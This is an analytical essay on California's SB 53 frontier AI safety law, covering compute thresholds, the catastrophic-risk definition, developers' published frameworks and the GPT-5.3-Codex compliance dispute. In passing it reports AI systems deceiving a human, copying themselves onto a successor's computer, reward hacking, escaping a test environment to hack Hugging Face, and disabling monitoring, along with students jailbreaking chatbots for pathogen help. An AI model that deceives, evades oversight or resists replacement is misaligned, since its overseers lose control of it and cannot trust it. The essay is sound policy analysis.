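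California has considered a test based on training costs before. SB 1047 would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. New York's RAISE Act, as MultiState described the proposal in 2025, also required at least $100 million in training costs. As chips improve, $100 million buys more operations, so the amount of compute needed to reach a spending threshold would rise without a new statute. But the law would have to specify whether the cost includes failed runs, researchers' salaries and chips that the company already owns. A highly capable model that was cheap to train would fall outside both this test and the compute test.

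Curl proposes that the department count all the compute that went into a model, including the work of earlier developers, but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. His example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. He worries that the Act might make Airbnb a frontier developer if it fine-tuned one for customer service. That is unlikely under the present wording because Airbnb itself would use so little compute. A more troubling possibility is that a specialist AI company could build a leading product on somebody else's open model and have no duties under the Act. Curl's test would cover such a company if the combined compute exceeded the threshold. However, "substantial" is vague, and Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

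The upper tier is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers, but its revenue test fits that aim poorly because it ignores money from investors. The department could recommend counting investment or research spending as well. Either would be about as hard to check at a private company as revenue is now.

| Test | Can the developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
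| Higher compute number | Mostly | Rarely | Misses efficient and distilled models |
| Capability test | No | Yes, for released models | The state must choose and renew the tests |
| Training cost | Mostly | Rarely | Disputes over which costs count |
| Company revenue or investment | Usually | For listed companies | Does not measure what a model can do |

### Definitions outside the review

The yearly review covers only three definitions, so the Governor's Office described it too broadly when it announced that the department would recommend updates "to the law". The section does not require the department to reconsider what counts as a catastrophic risk, including the figures of 50 victims and $1 billion, or which events are critical safety incidents. The review also excludes the definitions of "deploy", "affiliate" and "foundation model". An updated definition of "frontier model" is meant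 to cover only foundation models, so specialised systems would stay outside the Act.

Even so, a change to the three definitions would affect some of the Act's other definitions, because catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are defined in terms of frontier models. If the threshold rose to 10^27 operations, a developer would no longer have to report a serious incident involving a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, even though the wording of the incident definition had not changed. Legislators can change any of these terms without waiting for the department. The state recommendations of November 2026, as the news outlet CalMatters describes them, include faster incident reporting but no change to the coverage thresholds.

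## What counts as a catastrophic risk

A large frontier developer's framework, its risk assessments and its summaries for Cal OES all concern catastrophic risks, so this one definition sets the subject matter of most of the Act. Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code contains six conditions, according to the text on GovBuddy, and a risk must meet all of them:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
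2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity would contribute materially to the harm.
4. The harm would be more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
5. The harm would arise from a single incident.
6. In that incident, a frontier model would do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

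Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* shortens this definition to deployment outcomes that could lead to more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damages. It omits serious injuries, as well as the last two conditions, which exclude most of the harms that people associate with AI.

### Risk and harm

The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence cases, courts usually call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it, and a court would probably start from that test. A material risk must presumably be more than a remote possibility, but the Act gives no probability. A 10% chance of an accident that kills 40 people is not a catastrophic risk, because the harm is too small at any probability. A 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people is a catastrophic risk only if those odds are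 material, and the developer makes the first judgement about that.

Published experiments, even ones that hurt no one, make it harder for a developer whose later model escapes its controls to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis describes a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a person through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision. In another test, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer intended for its successor.

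Attorney General Rob Bonta makes a similar argument about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. But he is suing under older laws. To prove a catastrophic risk under the Act, he would have to show that harm on the scale of 50 victims or $1 billion, not just a break-in, was foreseeable.

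A catastrophic risk can exist before anyone is hurt. If tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a large developer has to address that risk under its framework even if no user has ever asked for such help. But if an accident that no reasonable developer could have foreseen killed 200 people, the deaths alone would not prove that there had been a catastrophic risk. Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk is one of the four kinds of events that developers must report to Cal OES.

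### The developer's contribution

The four listed activities cover roughly the whole life of a model. "Use" includes the developer's own work with the model, and "deployment" includes releasing it to customers who may misuse it. Storage matters because models can be stolen. Developers train refusals of dangerous requests into their models, but Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone with full control of a stolen model "can train those away". A developer that keeps its weights on a poorly protected server may therefore create a catastrophic risk without releasing the model.

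The model's contribution has to be material, but it need not be the only or main cause. Suppose a terrorist group has a laboratory, raw materials and a chemist, and a model solves the one step of the synthesis they could not work out. That contribution is material even though people did most of the work. If the model had only translated a centrifuge manual, its contribution would probably not be material.

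### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, because the Act's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Act does not combine casualties with property damage, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold.

The victim threshold has no scientific basis. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." The July 2025 draft required more than 100 victims. At a hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Wiener where he had got that figure, and lawmakers halved it to 50 in September.

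Property may be tangible or intangible, so software and data can count as well as buildings. It is less clear whether lost income counts. If a model acting by itself shut down the computers of every West Coast port for a week, traders might lose $3 billion in sales even though nothing was destroyed or stolen. According to the committee's July 2025 analysis, the draft at that time referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered such losses more easily than the enacted "damage to, or loss of, property".

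Under Section 22757.16, a loss in the value of equity (shares in a company) does not count as property damage. If an attack destroys $1.2 billion worth of equipment and the owner's share price also falls, only the equipment loss counts, but it is enough to meet the threshold. The theft of $1.2 billion worth of shares would probably count too, because the owners would lose the shares themselves, not just some of their value.

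The Act does not define a "single incident" either. If someone releases a pathogen once and people die of it over six months, the release is still one incident. Fraud is harder to classify. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, cheats 100,000 people out of $15,000 each, for a total of $1.5 billion. The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and this would plainly have been a scheme. Lawmakers later deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", so a developer could argue that the fraud is 100,000 separate thefts. The Attorney General could reply that one automated operation is one incident, and that courts must construe the Act liberally. The deletion strengthens the developer's argument, but a court could accept either argument.

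### The three kinds of conduct

Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts even if a person directs the model throughout. The help must be "expert-level", a term the Act does not define. The committee describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students tested whether chatbots would help people without special training make a dangerous pathogen. Within an hour, the students had got around the safeguards and identified four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The chatbots had also explained how to synthesise them and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. If accurate, such advice is roughly what a specialist would provide. The list does not include conventional explosives, so help with an ordinary truck bomb does not count, however many people it might kill.

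**Cyberattacks and crimes** count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Any one of the three, if meaningful, takes the conduct out of this category. A hacker who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack does not count even if it does $3 billion in damage.

The hacker's attack is hard to classify as evasion of the developer's control, even though the developer had forbidden such uses. The Act refers to the model evading control, and here the model obeys a user who is breaking the developer's rules. If every breach of a usage policy counted as evasion, the requirement that cyberattacks be unsupervised would have almost no effect.

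A largely automated espionage campaign is a closer case. Suppose the operators choose thirty companies as targets, and a model does nine-tenths of the work, from searching the networks for weaknesses to sorting the stolen files. If the operators only named the targets and returned a week later for the results, they probably did not exercise meaningful oversight, because choosing a target is not supervising the attack. If they read the model's findings and approved each break-in, they probably did, even if this took them twenty minutes a day. The July draft listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with or without human direction, so it would have included both versions.

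Even an unsupervised campaign might not meet the other conditions. Spying rarely injures anyone directly, copying files may not count as property loss because the companies still have the originals, and thirty break-ins may count as separate incidents. But a developer that discovered the campaign would have good reason to reassess its model, since the same skills could do much more damage if used to disable hospitals.

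To decide whether a model's conduct amounts to one of the four crimes, the reader must imagine that a human did it. Murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and the Act does not specify what state of mind to imagine for that human. An honest mistake by a human would not be murder, so if a widely used model gave hospitals the wrong dose of a drug and 70 patients died on one day, the error would probably not count.

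**Evading control.** A model can evade control without committing a crime, but the Act does not define control. The committee describes an AI system that was trained to play a boat-racing game and found that it could score more points by driving in circles and hitting other boats than by finishing the race. Its developers did not want this, but they could still switch the system off, so on a narrow reading it had not evaded their control. A model that disables its monitoring software or copies itself to an outside server has evaded control on any reading. The Act does not settle cases in between, such as a model that deletes a database after being told not to.

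The models in the Hugging Face attack had left their test environment. They had been told to hack, but no one had told them to leave it, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The break-in looks like both an unsupervised cyberattack and an evasion of control. But no one has reported 51 victims or $1 billion in lost property, so the actual harm was far below the Act's thresholds. Whether OpenAI's testing had posed a catastrophic risk depends instead on what such models could foreseeably have done if they had reached a more vulnerable target.

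### What the definition leaves out

Besides lost share value, the Act excludes three sources of risk.

The exclusion for public information applies when a source other than a foundation model offers the same information in "substantially similar form". A rival chatbot that gives the same answer does not meet this test. If a model merely repeats a recipe from a library textbook, the recipe is excluded. If the model also works out why the user's first batch failed and how to correct it, that advice can count because it is not in the textbook. A usable procedure that a model assembles from fragments of forty scientific papers can also count. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself using a published technique, because the danger lies in the attack rather than in an answer to a user.

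The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the military lawfully used a frontier model to disable an enemy's power grid, the developer would not have to treat the resulting deaths as a catastrophic risk. Unlawful federal activity can still count, as can anything a state or foreign government does. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful activity can also be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. Her objection is fair, because the exclusion not only protects the government from blame but also removes the danger from the developer's required assessments.

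Finally, the Act excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. For example, the exclusion would apply if a utility used a model to write customer emails and separate, faulty code opened the gates of a dam. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion adds little, but it reassures developers whose models are built into other companies' products.

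The simpler cases turn on one condition. Each row below assumes that the risk meets all the others.

| What could happen | Catastrophic risk? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes control and starts a fire that kills exactly 50 people | No | The Act requires more than 50 |
| The fire kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 | Yes | 55 people are dead or seriously injured |
| An escaped model causes 60 deaths in separate incidents over a year | No | No single incident has enough victims |
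| A model repeats a textbook's recipe for a chemical weapon | No | The information is already public |
| An automated cyberattack destroys nothing, but share prices fall by $2 billion | No | Lost equity value does not count |

### Why the definition matters for frameworks and assessments

A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, and how it handles the same dangers inside the company. It therefore has to consider whether a model can help with a biological weapon, attack computer networks unsupervised or get around its overseers, but not whether the model discriminates against job applicants or makes lonely users more isolated.

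The definition also limits which risk assessments large developers must summarise in their transparency reports and what the Act's ban on misleading statements about risk covers. If a developer knew that its chatbot encouraged self-harm and publicly denied it, the denial would probably not break that ban, because any resulting deaths would occur one at a time and involve none of the listed conduct. The state or the victims' families would have to rely on other laws.

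A developer must consider the dangers its model could pose, even if the model has never caused one of the listed harms. For example, if a model can already find weaknesses in industrial control systems and is getting better at working unsupervised, the developer should ask what would happen if it attacked a chemical plant.

### The dispute over its breadth

Both sides have criticised the definition. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that industry representatives considered it too broad. In a letter that the committee reprints, three trade groups also objected to the rule protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, calling its terms inherently subjective. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because the Act leaves many of the definition's words unexplained. But most of the changes lawmakers made in summer 2025 favoured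 the industry.

| Element | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
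| Public information, lawful federal activity, lost equity value | Not excluded | Excluded |

The main argument for a narrow definition is that the law should target dangers that AI adds. Newsom's expert group had recommended looking at this "marginal risk", the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee applied the idea to each kind of conduct. It reasoned that a search engine can point someone to articles about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can put the information together and guide the user through making a new pathogen. A second, practical argument is that a framework covering every social effect of AI would probably be long and vague, and other laws already deal with fraud, discrimination and privacy.

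Critics reply that the definition misses much of the danger. The committee cites the International AI Safety Report, which sorts the risks of frontier models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks include lost jobs, concentrated markets and dependence on a few models whose flaws could disrupt health care or finance. Almost none of these fit the Act's definition. Gradual harms fail the single-incident test, and even a sudden disaster can fall outside the definition if the model did nothing on the Act's list, as in the hospital error described above.

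Luskin criticises the thresholds as too high, arbitrary and hard to prove. She is writing about whistleblowers, for whom the Labor Code uses a slightly wider version of the definition. The objection is strongest in their case, because an employee may see a danger without being able to estimate its size. It matters less for frameworks, because a company that tests whether its model can help make a pathogen does not need to know whether the outbreak would kill 45 people or 60.

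The treatment of cyberattacks is the hardest part to defend. The committee justified including them by noting that a large attack once took a skilled computer scientist, whereas a model can now write the malicious code. That reasoning applies equally when an amateur directs the model, yet the enacted text excludes the amateur's attack. With weapons, the Act treats expert help to a human as dangerous in itself. The difference may be because help with hacking is hard to separate from ordinary security work, since defenders also ask models to find flaws in software. But the Act could have allowed for that by requiring expert-level assistance, as it does for weapons, and the harm would still have had to exceed 50 victims or $1 billion.

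The incidents of 2026 prompted a different objection, that the definition gives too little weight to near misses. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Wiener considers it a mistake that the Act did not cover the OpenAI hack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a broader law, which would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. As described, the proposal sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage, so it would apply to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. It would not address the gradual harms or hackers who use a model after its release.

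## The published frontier AI framework

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The section does not specify how prominent the framework must be to count as "conspicuously" published. Presumably, a link from the company's main safety page would be enough, but an unlinked file would not.

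### Which document counts

Several companies had safety policies before the Act, and two of them have since written a separate document to comply with it. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under SB 53, while its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. The new document also serves as a public summary of OpenAI's safety measures under the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act. xAI uses a single document.

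The choice of document matters because the duties to comply and to justify changes apply only to the framework. The Act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and has no procedure for designating one. The older policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to fit that definition, so the Attorney General could argue that a "voluntary" policy is part of the framework. He would have a stronger case against OpenAI, which writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". Anthropic can answer that the section requires only "a" framework, and that the company announced which document was its framework before the duty began.

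### The ten subjects

A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. OpenAI and xAI both cite the risk management framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. OpenAI writes only that these standards inform its approach, and the Act does not require it to follow them.

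The developer must also describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer chooses the thresholds and may set several tiers.

The developer must also explain how it applies safeguards in response to assessment results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The section does not forbid releasing a model after a bad result. OpenAI's own rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company gives no figure for those levels and decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "holistic judgment".

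The framework must cover the developer's use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It must also cover the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or the company's own staff. "Unreleased" presumably describes the weights, not the model, so the requirement would cover the weights of a model that customers can use online but not download. OpenAI lists encryption, detailed access logs and a rule that more than one person must approve access.

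Developers must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and which governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework. Those practices could range from giving a named executive a veto over releases to only asking department heads to confer.

The framework must also cover how the developer updates it and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The developer therefore largely decides when that separate reporting duty applies.

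Finally, the framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". For example, a company that lets a model write and run code on the company's servers has to explain how it would assess and manage the danger of the model learning to disable the software that records its actions, even if the company never sells the model. OpenAI applies its framework to internal models "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. That may be too narrow, because the word "including" in the statute suggests that other internal dangers count, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan a biological attack.

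The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. It does not prescribe thresholds, tests, safeguards or a maximum level of risk. A developer could require safeguards once a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or only once the model can make one without human help, and either would count as describing a threshold. A developer clearly violates the duty if it omits a subject, but a violation is much harder to show if it covers the subject badly.

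### Would "we do not use third parties" be enough?

A developer could probably satisfy the item on third parties by stating that it uses no outside assessors, since the item requires it to describe its approach and using none is one possible approach. Another part of the section requires the developer to summarise in its transparency report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which allows for no involvement. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits from the bill, so a court would hesitate to read a list of subjects to describe as a duty to get outside assessments.

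The argument against this reading is that a developer cannot describe how it approaches "using third parties" if it uses none. If saying no were always enough, a company could also write that it has no thresholds, no safeguards and no protection for its weights. The definition of a framework probably rules that out, because a document that only listed what the developer does not do would contain no protocols for managing risk. A developer can therefore probably decline to use outside assessors, but not to assess risk at all.

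OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators. This weak promise differs little from a refusal, because OpenAI could keep it without ever consulting any.

### Two developers' thresholds compared

OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as other chatbots improve. Tier 3 covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI writes that it tailors safeguards to the model's capability and deployment, and the framework does not assign particular safeguards to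 each tier.

In the first framework it published under the Act, dated 30 December, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a finished system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, the limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

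These are different kinds of threshold. A model that could guide a novice to a pathogen but refused 96% of restricted questions would reach OpenAI's Tier 2 and still pass xAI's test. Even a 4% answer rate may offer little protection against a persistent user. If every rephrasing of a question had an independent 4% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.96^20). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration. The honesty limit was weaker still, since a model could lie in 49% of the tests and pass. But both limits were numerical, so anyone who saw the results could have told whether xAI had met them.

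xAI (2026) replaced this framework with a version effective 30 June, which contains neither number. It refers to "risk tiers" for each category of risk but does not set them out.

| Subject | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Tiers based on help to novices and experts | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Refers to tiers without defining them |
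| Threshold for loss of control | Tiers based on autonomy and evading detection; mostly "exploratory" | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | No figure |
| Third-party assessment | "May" consult outside experts | Cites outside cyber tests; "may" give vetted testers unredacted documents | No section on it |
| Internal use | Covered "in some cases" | Reviews risks such as oversight evasion before extensive internal use | Must find risk acceptable before "use"; no separate rule for internal use |

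Anthropic says it also uses tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its clearest promise of outside scrutiny is in its voluntary policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. The legal duty to comply with a published framework may not cover that promise unless the Frontier Compliance Framework repeats it.

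### Reviews and revisions

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can conclude that no update is necessary, and it does not have to publish the review. OpenAI has committed to assessing its framework at least every 12 months, taking into account changes in the law, model capabilities and industry practice, and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

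If the developer makes a material modification to its framework, it must publish the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. The Act does not define "material". Correcting a job title would not qualify, and removing a limit on dangerous answers surely would. Adding a risk that the Act does not cover, such as election interference, is harder to classify.

The 30-day period starts when the framework is modified, so the public gets no advance warning. A developer could relax a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rule on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. It could argue that it had complied with its current framework throughout, even though its website showed a stricter one on the day of the release. The justification need not meet any standard. A company could write that the old rule was too expensive, and no agency has the power to reject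 that reason.

xAI's June revision is a good example because it changed a document that the company had itself presented as complying with the Act. Removing the only two numerical limits looks material on any reasonable reading. If xAI made the change on the effective date, it had until 30 July to publish a justification. The new framework does not contain one, or a list of changes, though the Act would allow xAI to publish its reasons on a separate page.

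The revision also strengthened parts of the framework. In December, xAI claimed enough security to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. The June version adds state-sponsored actors to the threats that xAI must plan for, and xAI now promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. In December, xAI reported that its models remained below the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional, but by June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help. That could justify new rules on hacking, but it does not explain why xAI removed the limit on biology and chemistry questions.

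Anthropic's change to the RSP drew more attention but had less legal significance. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, no longer makes that commitment unconditionally. Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

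Because Anthropic had designated a different document as its framework, the 30-day rule did not apply to this change, unless a court treated the RSP as part of the framework or Anthropic made a matching change to the framework. If the pause commitment had been in the framework, Anthropic would have had until 26 March to publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic published a post explaining its reasons and included a changelog in the new policy, so it voluntarily did much of what the Act would have required. The Act would not have prevented the change in either case, because a developer can still abandon such commitments openly. When Anthropic welcomed the law in December, it wrote that they "can't be abandoned quietly later".

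### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

No published study appears to have scored frameworks against the Act's ten subjects. The most detailed scores are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. The paper rates 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Most of the companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors, since a company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

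Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study rates only what companies wrote, and a low score does not imply a violation of the Act. Several of the criteria, such as having a dedicated risk officer or a process for finding unknown risks, are not among the ten subjects the Act requires a framework to cover.

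Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that without a changelog, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. The 30-day rule addresses that problem, at least for changes the developer considers material.

A later review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reports that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, finds some of the same faults and concludes that the frameworks still have "weak teeth" because some lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

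### The case for developer-written rules

The main argument for letting developers write their own rules is that they know the most. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Anthropic similarly warns against locking in technical approaches that "may not make sense over time". xAI's experience with cyber risk partly supports this argument, since a rule based on its December assessment would have been out of date by June.

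The reply is that requiring developers to follow their own frameworks rewards vagueness, since a developer can almost always claim to have provided "appropriate" safeguards but can't make the same claim if it exceeds a published limit of 1 in 20. In the first public dispute about compliance, OpenAI denied a watchdog group's claim that it had violated the Act and called the relevant wording in its Preparedness Framework ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026).

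The first year's evidence mostly supports the reply. xAI removed its numbers, OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outsiders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic keep a separate policy that goes beyond the legal requirements. This does not prove that fear of penalties caused any of these choices. Stelling and colleagues found vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" throughout frameworks published before the Act took effect.

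Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring each developer to publish a measurable limit for every kind of catastrophic risk. Developers would still choose their own limits, so some limits would be as lax as a dishonesty rate of 1 in 2. The state would have to set minimum standards to rule those out.

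## When a developer breaks its own framework or misstates its safety

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes, and it bars any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer can break both rules in the same event. For example, a large frontier developer would do so if it promised in its framework to have an outside laboratory test every model, skipped the test and then announced that the model had passed. The Act lists these violations as separate grounds for a penalty, according to the text on GovBuddy.

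### The duty to comply

A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act even if it meant well and nobody was harmed. For example, a developer violates the Act if its framework promises fourteen days of testing before every release and it stops after nine because the model looks safe. The word "implement" also covers failures unrelated to a particular release, such as never appointing the risk officer the framework describes.

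The duty probably applies only to promises about catastrophic risk, since the Act defines a framework as protocols for managing that risk. OpenAI's current framework also covers election interference. If the company neglected that part, the Attorney General would have trouble calling it a violation of the Act.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute about this duty began less than six weeks after the Act took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and classified it as "High" in cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model is classified as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it was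 the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks. On one of these, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI could not rule out the capability, so it applied the classification as a precaution, "activating the associated safeguards".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists those safeguards in a table. For High cyber capability, one entry reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions. The entry contains no condition about how independently the model can work.

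According to the risk column, models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI did not publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until May, so in February it apparently had to comply with the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place. Much of the evidence came from the system card, where OpenAI wrote that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report describes the company's safeguards and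 how well they work.

OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the rule. In the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that every internal deployment of a High cyber model required these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when the capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The spokesperson added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework.

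The critics' reading starts from the plain text of the safeguards column. OpenAI limited this requirement to "large-scale" deployment and could have added a limit based on autonomy, but it did not mention autonomy there. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomous capability as a claim it might make to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient. That suggests OpenAI had to demonstrate the lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report and could not use it as a reason to skip the report.

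Another table in the framework already calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any tracked category. If the cyber entry also depended on autonomy, it would add very little. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is the Midas Project's own account, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with Calvin.

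OpenAI's reading relies on the table as a whole. The safeguards respond to the risks in the neighbouring column, and the only risk there that clearly involves a misaligned model depends on autonomy. The framework also calls the safeguards "guidelines" and tells staff to identify plausible ways the harm could happen in a given deployment before choosing them. If a model cannot act alone for long, the path to this harm may not exist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the 2025 revision, reads the cyber entry much as the critics do but qualifies that reading with "probably".

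The critics' reading fits the words better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. But even on its own reading, OpenAI's position depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the evidence for that was weak. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this ability. In the model's card, it described results in the simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and a federal testing centre saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours. In OpenAI's favour, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a benchmark run by the security company Irregular. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its claim, because an earlier and weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

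OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It classified the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that ability out, but did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action under the Act over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal deployment. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is close to the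 danger described in the framework's risk column, but it does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

### Who decides what a framework means

The Act gives no agency the power to issue a binding interpretation of a framework, so a court would have the final word, probably long after the model's release. Gallagher objects that no independent body can resolve a dispute over what a framework means before the model is released.

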